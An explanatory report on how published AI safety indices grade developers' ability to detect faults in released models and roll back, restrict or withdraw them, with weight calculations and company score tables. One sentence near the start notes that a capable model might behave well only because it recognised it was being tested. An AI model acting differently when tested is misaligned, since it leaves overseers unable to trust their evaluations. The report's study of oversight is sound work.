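# How AI developer safety indices measure the capacity to correct deployed models

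## What it takes to correct a released model, and who grades developers on it

An AI safety index is a published comparison of how well AI developers manage the risks of their products. Such indices have appeared since 2023. Most give each company a letter or percentage grade in several areas, such as testing before release or internal governance, and combine these into an overall grade. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, list regulators, investors and business customers among those who can use the results.

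Correctability, one narrow part of what a developer has to get right, is the ability to detect a fault in a released model and to restrict, replace or withdraw the model before it does much more harm. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains why testing before release cannot substitute for correctability. Testers will not foresee every use, and a capable model might behave well only because it has recognised the test. A model can also become more dangerous after release, when users find better ways to prompt it or connect it to outside tools.

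Outsiders mostly see what a developer writes about correcting its models, which can understate or overstate how well it can correct them. A high grade might therefore reflect a working capacity or only a well-written policy, and it takes some care to find out which.

### Four steps and the cost of delay

Correcting a released model takes four steps: somebody detects the fault, somebody with the authority decides to act, engineers make the change, and somebody confirms that it worked. O'Brien and colleagues adapted much the same sequence from US guidance on computer security incidents. Their version adds a preparation stage, followed by monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. A company that has already agreed on triggers for action, named the people in charge and warned its customers by contract can probably act within hours, while an unprepared company would take longer.

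Developers can detect problems by automatically scanning the model's inputs and outputs, repeatedly testing the released version, and following the news and reports from users and outside researchers. *Deployment corrections* describes a hypothetical case in which a company learns from investigative journalists that someone has used its model to run a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. Staff also have to separate real incidents from authorised security tests and false alarms, and they learn to ignore the system if there are too many false alarms.

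Non-technical concerns can delay the decision to shut a model down. A shutdown may break the products that customers have built on the model and send those customers to a competitor. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither model had been out long enough for many businesses to depend on it, and they worry that companies will hesitate more over models built into many other products. It also matters who has the authority to decide. Any worker on Toyota's production line can pull a cord to stop the line, but AI companies are less clear about who can halt a deployment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes a recommendation that Google DeepMind establish clear decision-making authority, since outsiders cannot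 tell which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

Once somebody has decided to act, engineers need existing tools that they have practised using. Before they restore normal service, they have to repeat the tests that exposed the fault and look for its cause. Skipping these checks is tempting because the incident feels finished.

An invented example shows how the steps add up. Suppose a developer updates a chat assistant, and the new version gives dangerous advice about mixing medicines in 50 conversations a day. Staff need 21 days to notice, 2 days to agree on going back to the old version, and 1 day to do it. As a rough rule:

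total harm ≈ harm per day × days until the harm stops

At 50 a day for 24 days, the fault causes 1,200 bad conversations. Cutting the rollback time from a day to an hour would prevent about 48 of them, or 4%. Noticing the fault after 7 days instead would prevent 700, or more than half.

The time spent confirming a fix adds to the total only if the fix has failed. Suppose the bad advice came from separate instructions that the rollback didn't change. A check the next day would limit the extra damage to 50 conversations. If nobody checks for two weeks, the extra damage is 700 conversations, as many as faster detection would have prevented.

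The rule is crude because it treats the rate of harm as constant, although the rate usually climbs as more people adopt a model, and because it adds harms together, although for some dangers a single event is enough. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a model that explains how to design a new pathogen. The damage may be done by the time the text reaches a user, so they want a filter to block it automatically, without a human decision. For more ordinary faults the rule works well enough, and it suggests that anyone grading correctability should give considerable weight to detection, which is also the step outsiders can see least.

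### Rollback, restriction, withdrawal and deprecation

A rollback replaces a deployed model with an earlier version. It works only if the earlier version still exists, the company can still run it at full scale, and it does not have the same fault.

Restriction leaves the model in service but limits who can use it, which features are available, how often it can be used or what it can be used for. This reduces the daily harm while the slower work continues. In the example above, if the company had switched off medical answers on day 21 and cut bad conversations from 50 to 5 a day, the remaining three days would have produced 15 bad conversations instead of 150.

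Withdrawal means taking a model out of service because of a fault, a danger or an official order. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department cited national security when it ordered the suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of its public release. This withdrawal shows little about how quickly Anthropic would have noticed a fault on its own, because the government made the decision.

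Deprecation is the announced, scheduled retirement of a model, usually for commercial or technical reasons. As with a withdrawal, customers can no longer use the model, but the reason and the notice they get are different. A company that retires old models in an orderly way shows that it can switch a model off and move customers elsewhere, which is part of the third step, but not that it can find a fault or make a hard decision quickly. Retirement can even hinder correction if the company has dismantled the version it would need to roll back to.

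A developer may combine several of these. O'Brien and colleagues sketch a response to the pathogen case in which the developer, after an emergency meeting, restricts the current model to approved customers with safety-critical needs and rolls everyone else back to the previous generation until engineers have fixed the problem.

### Five classes of correction, and what open weights leave of them

*Deployment corrections* sorts the available measures into five classes. Rollback is not a separate class, but the paper includes it as a fallback for customers who would otherwise lose service. The paper covers models that people reach through the developer's own interface, and it warns that the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for open-source models. The same is true of any model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model. The right-hand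 column below shows what the developer can still do in each class after such a release.

| Class | Examples | Once the weights are open |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Blocking certain users or groups; keeping access only for approved ones | Possible only on the developer's own hosted service |
| Access frequency limits | Caps on prompts per hour, on calls to other software, on the number of users or applications | Possible only on the developer's own hosted service |
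| Capability or feature restrictions | Output filters; a smaller context window (the text a model can take in at once); less autonomy; no fine-tuning (further training by customers) | Possible on the hosted service; elsewhere the developer can offer a corrected file, which nobody has to install |
| Use-case restrictions | Bans on high-stakes uses; narrower versions of the model; no web browsing or other tools | Licence terms can still forbid a use, but the developer can rarely see or stop a breach |
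| Shutdown | Removal from the market; powering off; deletion; no return to service before an independent review | The developer can close its own service and download page, while existing copies keep working |

When somebody uses a model over the internet, each request passes through computers that the developer controls, so the developer can refuse it, filter it or send it to a different model. A downloaded copy runs on somebody else's machine and doesn't need to contact the developer again. Its owner can duplicate it, remove any filter that came with it and retrain it to remove its safety behaviors. A cloud company that runs a copy for customers can stop doing so, but that doesn't affect copies running elsewhere. Stolen or leaked weights create the same problem, which is one reason O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to keep control over access to their models.

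Developers of open models disagree. The French company Mistral, which came last in the 2026 AI Safety Index, told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the index penalises open-source work. It argued that its customers can build in whatever safety controls their own setting requires, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few powerful companies. Outside researchers who can study a model's internals may well find faults sooner, and detection was the step that took the most resources in the example. A business that runs its own copy can also repair it without waiting for anyone else. But no one can repair every copy at once, and people who want the fault will keep the faulty version. As for the low grade, the Future of Life Institute's recommendations to Mistral concern a missing safety framework, weak results on safety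 benchmarks and a leadership that plays down extreme risks, and do not include an end to releasing weights.

### The indices

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, produces the best-known index. It has a panel of outside experts grade a file of evidence on each company. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scores developers' safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will assess and limit severe risks. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton produce Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a checklist of what companies disclose about their models. Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch alone and described it as unfunded in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024).

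| Index | Publisher | First edition | Latest edition | Companies in latest | Evidence | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | November 2024 | July 2026 | 9 | Public material, plus a survey that 5 of the 9 companies answered | A+ to F (4.3 to 0) |
| SaferAI ratings | SaferAI | 2024 | July 2026 | 12 in the 2025 study | Published safety frameworks | 0–100% |
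| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Stanford CRFM, with MIT and Princeton researchers | October 2023 | December 2025 | 13 | Companies' own reports; for 6 companies, information that the index team gathered | 0–100 points |
| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman | April 2024 | September 2025 | 7 | Public information | 0–100% |

None of the four seems to have had a new edition since July 2026. On 2 December the Future of Life Institute still presented its summer edition as the current one. AI Lab Watch will probably not have another, since Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025 and left open whether anybody would take it over. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a similarly named "Safety Index", which tests how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Better refusals would lower the harm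 per day, but the test does not measure whether a company can notice a fault and fix it.

Five developers appear in all four indices, if SaferAI's list is taken to be the twelve it scored in the 2025 study: Anthropic, Google or its DeepMind division, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic led both the AI Safety Index, with a C+, and SaferAI's 2025 scoring, with 34%. The two indices use different criteria, so the 34% is not necessarily a worse result than the C+. SaferAI's criteria adapt practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and Stelling and colleagues call them an aspirational benchmark.

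The indices also have four separate publishers but are not fully independent of one another. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some evidence supplied by SaferAI for its domain on safety frameworks, though its own reviewers do the grading. It also takes part of its list of companies' safety research from AI Lab Watch. Two indices may therefore agree about a company because they rely on the same evidence.

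The graders also have their own views and interests. The Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios observed that several members of its panel share its concerns. SaferAI helped the company G42 write its safety framework, which then came third of twelve in SaferAI's scoring, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. These facts are reasons to want grades that other people can check, though they don't show that any grade is wrong.

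### Validity and reliability

Two tests from measurement theory, validity and reliability, help in judging an index's scores. A score is valid if it measures what people take it to measure. It is reliable if different scorers, or the same scorers at a later date, would give the same evidence the same score.

A score can be reliable without being valid, or the reverse. If a grader counts the pages of each company's incident response plan, anyone who repeats the count will get the same number. That score is highly reliable, but it has almost no validity as a measure of correctability, because a company can have a long plan that nobody reads. Another grader might use general impressions to estimate how fast each company could pull a dangerous model. That grader is asking the right question, but two people answering it this way could easily disagree by a wide margin, and a reader would have no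 way of knowing which answer to trust.

The validity of these indices is limited mainly by the evidence available to them. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, that poor transparency is therefore difficult to distinguish from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Stelling and colleagues concede that their method may underrate a company with strong internal practices but thin documents, and overrate one that promises much and does not follow through. This problem is more serious for correctability than for, say, whistleblowing policy, because a rollback procedure may look excellent on paper even if nobody has ever practised it, while a published whistleblowing policy is at least part of what is being graded.

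Reliability depends more on the scorers and their instructions. SaferAI's scale gives 25% to a criterion that a framework "partially" addresses and 50% to one that it "moderately" addresses, and Stelling and colleagues admit that the boundary is not always sharp. Two careful readers could therefore score the same paragraph 25 percentage points apart on that criterion. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote of his own percentages that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information.

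Two indices can disagree because they measure different things, which is a question of validity rather than reliability. SaferAI's study gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each index counts. They scored only explicit commitments, and Meta's framework had more detailed ones than DeepMind's on monitoring models after release, whereas other indices also count safety research and other documents. A reader interested in correctability might reasonably prefer SaferAI's focus here, provided Meta does the monitoring it describes. Reliability would be in question if a second team applied SaferAI's checklist to the same two documents and put DeepMind ahead. A few borderline judgments would be enough to reverse the order, because the companies are only one percentage point apart.

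## Scoring published safety frameworks

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by late 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), though implementation could be mixed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared these frameworks without grading them. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features such as testing both before and after release, internal and external oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy.

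SaferAI scores the frameworks themselves. For correctability, its scores are evidence of what a company has promised to do if a released model turns out to be dangerous. The scores cover only severe risks, such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks. A framework can reasonably leave out a fault like the bad medical advice in the earlier example, so readers can learn little from a score about how the company would handle it.

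### How SaferAI turns a document into a percentage

SaferAI's scorers read only the frameworks. For their first ratings, in 2024, they also counted research papers and developers' reports on individual models. Stelling and colleagues excluded those sources from their study of twelve companies because large companies publish more, which gave them an advantage, and because a paper about something a company did once does not show that the company still does it. For example, Anthropic described a form of open-ended testing in 2022, but outsiders cannot tell from the paper whether the company continued it.

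The scorers compare each framework with 65 criteria in four groups, which SaferAI calls dimensions:

- Risk identification covers what could go wrong, including dangers that nobody has listed yet.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would show that a model has reached the limit.
- Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and the monitoring that shows whether they still work.
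- Risk governance covers who decides, who can challenge the decision and whom the company informs.

SaferAI wants each company's framework to link two kinds of measurement with an if-then rule. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous a model is, usually by testing what it can do. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. Under the rule, if the model reaches a given level of ability, the safeguards must reach a given level of strength. A company that cannot make the safeguards strong enough should stop until it can.

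Each criterion has a short checklist, and the scorers choose one of seven values: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework scores 0% if it does not mention the practice, 10% if it only acknowledges it, and 100% if it describes it to the highest possible standard. Firm promises, such as "we will", score higher than discretionary ones, such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance, then two more checked that both had treated the companies alike. Stelling and colleagues published a reason for each of the 780 scores, with the passages they relied on.

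The total is a weighted average. Each dimension counts for a quarter, and SaferAI divides that quarter among smaller groups and then among single criteria. To find what one criterion is worth, multiply the weights along its branch. The criterion on halting until safeguards are good enough has 20% of a group that has 65% of its dimension:

0.25 × 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.0325, or 3.25% of the total score

### How much of the score concerns correction

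The same multiplication gives a weight for everything in SaferAI's list that bears on correction. The table below uses a broad definition that includes the rules on who makes decisions and repeated testing of a model's abilities, which may reveal a danger the company missed before release.

| What the criteria cover | Number of criteria | Words from the scoring rules | Share of total score |
|---|---|---|---|
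| Halting when safeguards fall short | 1 | "The company details processes for de-deployment" (one of three items) | 3.25% |
| Monitoring of a model's dangerous abilities: thoroughness, frequency, allowance for later improvements, outside review, outside repetition | 5 | "some process for regularly re-conducting evaluations" | 5.00% |
| Monitoring of safeguards: method, outside review, outside repetition | 3 | "systematic, ongoing monitoring to ensure mitigation effectiveness" | 5.00% |
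| Reporting of test results: sharing them, and not interfering with outside findings | 2 | notifying authorities "in a timely manner" | 1.25% |
| New risks after release: finding them, and adding them to the company's risk analysis | 2 | "a structured process for identifying novel risk domains" | 1.25% |
| Who decides: named owners for each risk, a management risk committee, rules for go/no-go decisions | 3 | "how key development and deployment decisions are made" | 4.69% |
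| Escalation in an incident | 1 | "the actions that will be taken in case of an incident" | 1.56% |
| Risk culture | 1 | "risk training, safety drills" | 0.83% |
| Sharing information with other companies and governments | 1 | "what information will be shared externally and with whom" | 0.42% |
| Total | 19 | | 23.25% |

Of the 65 criteria, 19 have some bearing on correction, and they carry a little under a quarter of the weight. This count is generous, because a company could satisfy most of the monitoring criteria by retesting its model in the laboratory without looking at how people use it, and the rules on go/no-go decisions mainly concern whether to release a model. SaferAI has no separate criterion for incident reporting, which it covers partly under escalation and partly under information sharing.

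Five criteria deal directly with a model in use: one on halting, one on the method for checking that safeguards still work, two on new risks after release, and one on escalation. Together they account for 8.06% of the total, slightly less than the 8.75% for the five criteria on risk tolerance, which concern how a company sets and states the harm it is willing to accept.

Even the 8% includes much besides correction. Only one of the three items on the halting criterion's checklist covers how the company would take a model out of service. If each item counts equally (SaferAI does not give a split), written withdrawal procedures are worth about 1.1% of the total and an incident plan another 1.6%. A framework with neither would gain less than three percentage points by adding flawless versions of both. None of the 65 criteria covers a rollback procedure or a target time for acting.

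SaferAI built its list to assess risk management as a whole, so giving correction a low weight is reasonable. But it makes the total score almost useless for judging correctability. Readers interested in correctability need the scores for the individual criteria.

### Halting development and correcting a released model

When a company halts development, it stops training or preparing a more dangerous model, but its customers keep using the current one, with any faults it has. Correcting a released model changes what those customers use. A company could pause all training and still serve a faulty model for months, or it could withdraw the faulty model immediately and keep training the next one.

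SaferAI puts both under the halting criterion, and the scores don't show which of them a company has promised. In the main text of their study, Stelling and colleagues give four companies the top score of 50%:

- OpenAI promises to "halt further development" when a model reaches a critical level of ability, but its framework does not address withdrawal.
- Anthropic promises to pause the training of more capable models and mentions withdrawal as a last resort. For models already in use it makes a softer promise, to act promptly to bring the interim risk down to an acceptable level.
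- Meta promises to stop development if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival's model could do the same damage, the condition would not apply.
- xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if it judges the risks "material and unjustifiable".

SaferAI scores both OpenAI and xAI at 50% here, but marks them down for different reasons. OpenAI's commitment is firm but concerns future models, while xAI's concerns the system people are using but is vague. A hospital that wants to know whether its supplier would withdraw a dangerous model can't find out from the score, though it could learn something from the passages SaferAI publishes with it.

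### What the twelve frameworks contain

Total scores in the study range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 51% if it copied the best passage any of the twelve companies had written on each criterion. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies not adopting what others have already written.

The frameworks are better at describing how a company would release a model than what it would do if the release went wrong. Nine of the twelve companies score 50% or more for their rules on go/no-go decisions. On escalation, five of them (Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere) score 10% or less. The chip maker NVIDIA has the highest escalation score, 75%, and promises regular safety drills to test its emergency plans. Drills are the closest thing in these documents to evidence of a practised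 response. OpenAI included them in an early version of its framework but later removed them.

The frameworks often leave the final decision with the company's leaders. OpenAI's framework makes its leadership responsible for all final decisions, including accepting any remaining risk, although the board of directors can reverse them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. Outsiders at least know whom they would have to persuade under these arrangements. Google DeepMind's framework used to name three internal councils, but a later version replaced them with an "appropriate governance function".

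Scores are low for detection, the step that took most of the time in the earlier example. Nine of the twelve companies score 10% or less on processes for finding new kinds of risk after release. Meta scores highest because it plans workshops with outside experts and is willing to add new categories of risk. However, Stelling and colleagues point out that Meta updates its risk analysis only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end, so a model that gave substantial help with half of an attack might not trigger an update.

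Google DeepMind gets the highest score, 75%, for monitoring whether its safeguards still work. The passage behind this score allows the company to update its safeguards "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", which seems to conflict with SaferAI's rule on discretionary language. Stelling and colleagues themselves cite the same passage elsewhere as an example of such language, and they list it among the places where DeepMind weakened its framework. The previous version named the information the company would watch, including misuse incidents and the results of continued testing, while the newer one refers only to monitoring in general.

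SaferAI does not publish a separate score for correction, but its weights can be used to calculate one. The table below does this for the five criteria that deal directly with a model in use. It covers the five developers that appear in all four indices, plus G42 and NVIDIA, which score well on escalation. The scores come from the study's appendix.

| Company | Halting and withdrawal | Monitoring of safeguards (method) | New risks after release | Escalation | All five criteria, weighted | Same, without halting |
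|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 75% | 50% | 75% | 10% | 56% | 44% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 5% | 75% | 48% | 46% |
| G42 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% | 35% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 34% | 40% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 13% | 50% | 32% | 19% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 25% | 5% | 75% | 32% | 36% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 50% | 18% | 0% | 19% | 25% |

Meta ranks ahead of Anthropic here, although its total score is far lower. Much of its lead comes from the halting criterion, where it earns credit mainly for a promise about development. Without that criterion, Anthropic is slightly ahead. Meta has the most developed written process for discovering new problems but almost nothing on what it would do next.

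These figures are uncertain because several scores in the appendix differ from those in the main text. For halting, the main text gives Meta and OpenAI 50% each, while the appendix gives them 75% and 25% respectively. For escalation, the main text gives Anthropic 50%, while the appendix gives it 75%. Using the main text's scores, Meta and Anthropic score about the same on the five criteria, at 43 or 44%. With either set of scores, Google DeepMind is well behind both, and no company has strong written commitments on every step.

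### From the 2025 ratings to the 2026 update

In July 2025, SaferAI rated Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and judged none of them better than "weak". The later study changed these figures by no more than two points. SaferAI's current ratings date from July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

The twelve-company study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. By June 2026, Anthropic's was at version 3.2 and DeepMind's at version 3.1, and Meta had published a second framework alongside its first. OpenAI was still using its version from April 2025 and xAI its version from August 2025.

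The change directly affects Anthropic's correction scores. Version 3 of its framework, released in February 2026, removed the promise to pause without waiting for competitors, which had helped earn the company 50% on the halting criterion. Anthropic published a long explanation, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. The explanation helps outsiders judge the change, but the company still promises less than it did.

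xAI's revision in August 2025 went the same way on incidents. An earlier draft had committed the company to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, and the new version reads "we may notify". Stelling and colleagues lowered its escalation score as a result. Nobody outside xAI knows whether the people who would make that call now behave any differently.

### Written promises as evidence of working capacity

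SaferAI gives a developer 0% for escalation if its framework does not mention incidents, even if the developer has on-call engineers who practise a rollback every month and can finish it within an hour. A developer that has never thought about rollbacks, and whose framework also omits incidents, gets the same score. A developer with a detailed plan that nobody has rehearsed might get 75%.

Something like the first case probably exists among the twelve. Microsoft scores 10% or less for escalation, yet it runs one of the world's largest cloud services and almost certainly has a procedure for incidents. Stelling and colleagues suggest that large companies may not have applied their existing governance experience to their frameworks. The score doesn't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that Microsoft's procedures for server failures would be of little use against a model that behaves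 dangerously while running without technical faults.

A company can also score well for a promise it does not keep. SaferAI gives xAI 75% for its commitment to report publicly on the risks of its models. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (the usual public report on a model's abilities and limits), although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Breaking a promise in this way does not change the score under SaferAI's method, because the promise is still in the document.

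SaferAI's scorers have seen only a company's framework, not what the company does, but their scale is easy to misread as a measure of implementation. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explained a score of 100% as meaning that a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary fashion. SaferAI's own definitions encourage that reading, since at 90% they require that implementation "appears complete, robust, and mature". The scorers also don't assess whether the practice is any good, so a company can earn full credit for a threshold that is set too high to catch anything.

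Stelling and colleagues acknowledge these gaps but defend the method. They chose practices that they think companies should document publicly, so an omission is a failing in itself. A framework also commits a company to repeating a practice, whereas other evidence may show only that the company did it once. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, gave a similar explanation for Google's low score in 2025, saying that the company did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies. Detailed promises may expose a company to legal claims, and Stelling and colleagues see that exposure as part of the purpose of making them.

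The law partly supports this argument. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large AI developer violates its own framework. If the framework makes no commitments about incidents, the company cannot violate it by handling one badly, and if it says only that the company "may" shut a system down, the company can leave the system running. It is still unclear, however, what would count as a violation. The law could also lead a cautious legal department to publish as little as possible about a company's procedures, even if they are excellent.

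A company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scores best on 24 of the 65 criteria. One explanation Stelling and colleagues offer is that smaller developers face less pressure to carry out what they write. This may apply to escalation, where NVIDIA leads in the main text but shares the top score with G42 and Anthropic in the appendix. An emergency plan is easier to publish when few people depend on the model and an emergency is unlikely.

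Scoring published commitments is a good way to hold companies to account but a weaker way to measure whether they can correct a deployed model. The commitments are still some evidence of that capacity. A company that has agreed on triggers and named a decision-maker has done part of the preparation that shortens a crisis, and writing a specific plan is difficult without thinking the problem through. A specific procedure should therefore make a reader somewhat more confident that the company could act, while its absence should lower that confidence by less, because companies can have several innocent reasons for leaving a procedure out of a public document.

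An earlier paper, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), proposes seven criteria with 21 indicators, and each criterion is graded from A to F. The criteria cover effectiveness, meaning whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, and adherence, meaning whether the company is likely to follow it. For correctability, these are better questions than whether a procedure appears in the text, but they are harder to answer from outside the company, and the paper does not grade any companies. Guidelight AI Standards faced the same difficulty as SaferAI when it graded companies in August 2026 on having a written containment plan.

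Audits could supply some of the missing evidence, because an auditor with access can ask for the records of a drill or watch one. G42 promises annual external audits of its compliance with its framework. In the version of its framework that SaferAI scored, Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer under those terms could confirm that Anthropic had written the incident procedures it promised without finding out whether they would get a dangerous model out of service in time.

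## Expert panels grading a file of evidence

SaferAI's scorers see only what a company has promised. The Future of Life Institute gives the reviewers for its AI Safety Index lawsuits, press reports, test results and companies' survey answers along with the frameworks, so they also see some of what happened afterwards. They can mark down a company that has a good incident plan but a bad record. How far the index penalizes a poor record of correcting deployed models depends on which evidence the institute provides and how it combines the reviewers' judgments.

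### From evidence to grade

For the Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, the institute chose nine companies based on a leaderboard of model performance from 11 April 2026, evidence of continued investment, and coverage of North America, Europe and Asia. It then collected facts about each company under 37 indicators in six domains. It stopped collecting on 3 June 2026, so the incident record that reviewers graded does not include the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 later that month.

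Seven reviewers received the grading sheets. They include machine-learning professors such as Stuart Russell and David Krueger, the governance scholar Robert Trager, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. None of their published biographies mentions running incident response for a large online service, which is probably the most useful experience for judging a rollback plan. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that the panel cannot cover every relevant field.

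Reviewers graded only the domains that matched their expertise, and they gave each company one letter grade per domain rather than grading individual indicators. The institute sets no weights within a domain, so one reviewer can base a grade mostly on test results and another mostly on a scandal. A short scale defines each letter so that reviewers judge companies against a fixed standard and not against each other. The institute converts the letters to numbers, averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores.

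The institute admits that giving experts this much discretion makes consistent grading harder. It publishes the average grades and a selection of comments but keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the experts disagreed about a company or how much weight each gave to its handling of incidents.

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance & Accountability | Information Sharing |
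|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
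| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The table follows the published scorecard, which gives OpenAI a C, although the report's text gives the same score a C+. The trade publication eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions buyers that the grades are averaged expert assessments, not an audit of products in use. It advises them to ask suppliers directly for their incident-response procedures and arrangements for monitoring models after release.

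### What four indicators are worth

Four of the 37 indicators bear on correction. Suppose that reviewers count every indicator in a domain equally. Major Safety Incidents & Response is one of nine indicators in Current Harms, which is one of six domains:

1/6 × 1/9 = 1/54, or about 1.9% of the overall score

On a scale that runs to 4.3, this is about 0.08 points. A company that went from the worst possible record to the best would gain roughly a quarter of the step from C to C+. The same calculation for all four indicators gives:

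| Indicator | Domain and number of indicators | Share of overall score | Points out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major Safety Incidents & Response | Current Harms, 9 | 1.9% | 0.08 |
| Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications | Information Sharing, 10 | 1.7% | 0.07 |
| Risk Treatment | Safety Frameworks, 4 | 4.2% | 0.18 |
| Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions | Existential Safety, 4 | 4.2% | 0.18 |
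| Total | | 11.9% | 0.51 |

Even 11.9% is an overestimate, because much of what these indicators cover has nothing to do with correcting a released model. Oddly, a company's plans for treating risk count for more than twice as much as its record of real incidents, because the Safety Frameworks domain has only four indicators.

Reviewers did not have to weight indicators equally. The incidents indicator's share would rise to 1/12, or 0.36 points, if they all based half of their Current Harms grade on incidents, and would fall to zero if they all ignored incidents.

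Judging by the grades, some reviewers gave incidents a lot of weight. The Current Harms domain includes four sets of safety benchmarks, standard tests of how a model behaves. xAI's average equals Google DeepMind's on three of them and is better on the fourth. Yet xAI received an F for the domain and Google DeepMind a C, a gap worth at least 0.2 points in the overall score. The reviewers' published criticism of xAI in this domain is about its chatbot Grok mass-producing sexualised images, some of them of minors. Google DeepMind's stronger watermarking of AI-generated content may explain part of the gap, but the incident probably lowered xAI's score by more than 0.08 points.

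### The incident record and its grading scale

In 2026, the Future of Life Institute added an indicator called Major Safety Incidents & Response. It covers publicly reported incidents in which a company's AI products caused or could have caused serious harm, and how the company responded. For each company, the grading sheet briefly describes the incidents and usually includes the company's public reply.

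These accounts are hard to compare. OpenAI's entry is mostly about deaths and violent crimes in which ChatGPT allegedly played a part, while Mistral's is about hackers who stole its source code. Recovering from a theft is different from correcting a model. A company with hundreds of millions of users also has more chances to appear in the record than a company with few users.

Most entries record a denial, an apology or a new policy. They seldom include when the company first noticed the problem, how long the fix took or whether anyone checked that it worked. A grader would need these facts to judge how well a company can correct a deployed model. OpenAI's entry is more useful because it includes the company's survey answers on emergency response.

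The sheet also seems to contain a filing error. It lists answers on emergency response under Alibaba Cloud, which did not return the survey. In the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute printed nearly identical answers under Z.ai, which did return it. Reviewers had the full survey responses and could have spotted the mistake, and the 2026 report's summary credits Z.ai with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure". Still, Z.ai finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud. With equal weights, a full letter grade on this indicator is worth about 0.02 points, so such a mistake can move a company's score by more than the gap between two companies.

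In the Winter 2025 edition, the institute also filed such answers under incident reporting, in the Information Sharing domain. This evidence now counts towards the Current Harms grade, where the panel weighs it alongside benchmark results.

The grading scale for Current Harms leaves little room for the quality of a company's response:

- An A means no meaningful safety failures, strong resistance to attacks and negligible potential for harm.
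- A B means rare moderate failures, high robustness and good control of serious harms.
- A C means occasional moderate failures, reasonable robustness and serious harms that are mostly under control.
- A D means frequent failures, weak robustness and poor control of serious harms.
- An F means widespread failures, minimal or ineffective safeguards and uncontrolled serious harms.

The scale does not mention how quickly a company noticed a fault, whether it told the public or how well it repaired the damage. Suppose two companies release the same faulty update, and one rolls it back within a day while the other takes a month. One reviewer could decide that the faster company had its harms under better control, while another could reasonably give both a C for an occasional moderate failure.

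The scale might even work against companies that look for misuse of their models. In 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that used its coding tool, banned the accounts and published a report, and the episode is now in its incident record. A company that had never looked would have had nothing to publish. The panel doesn't seem to have held the episode against Anthropic, which has the highest grade in the domain, but the written scale gives reviewers no reason to reward companies for looking.

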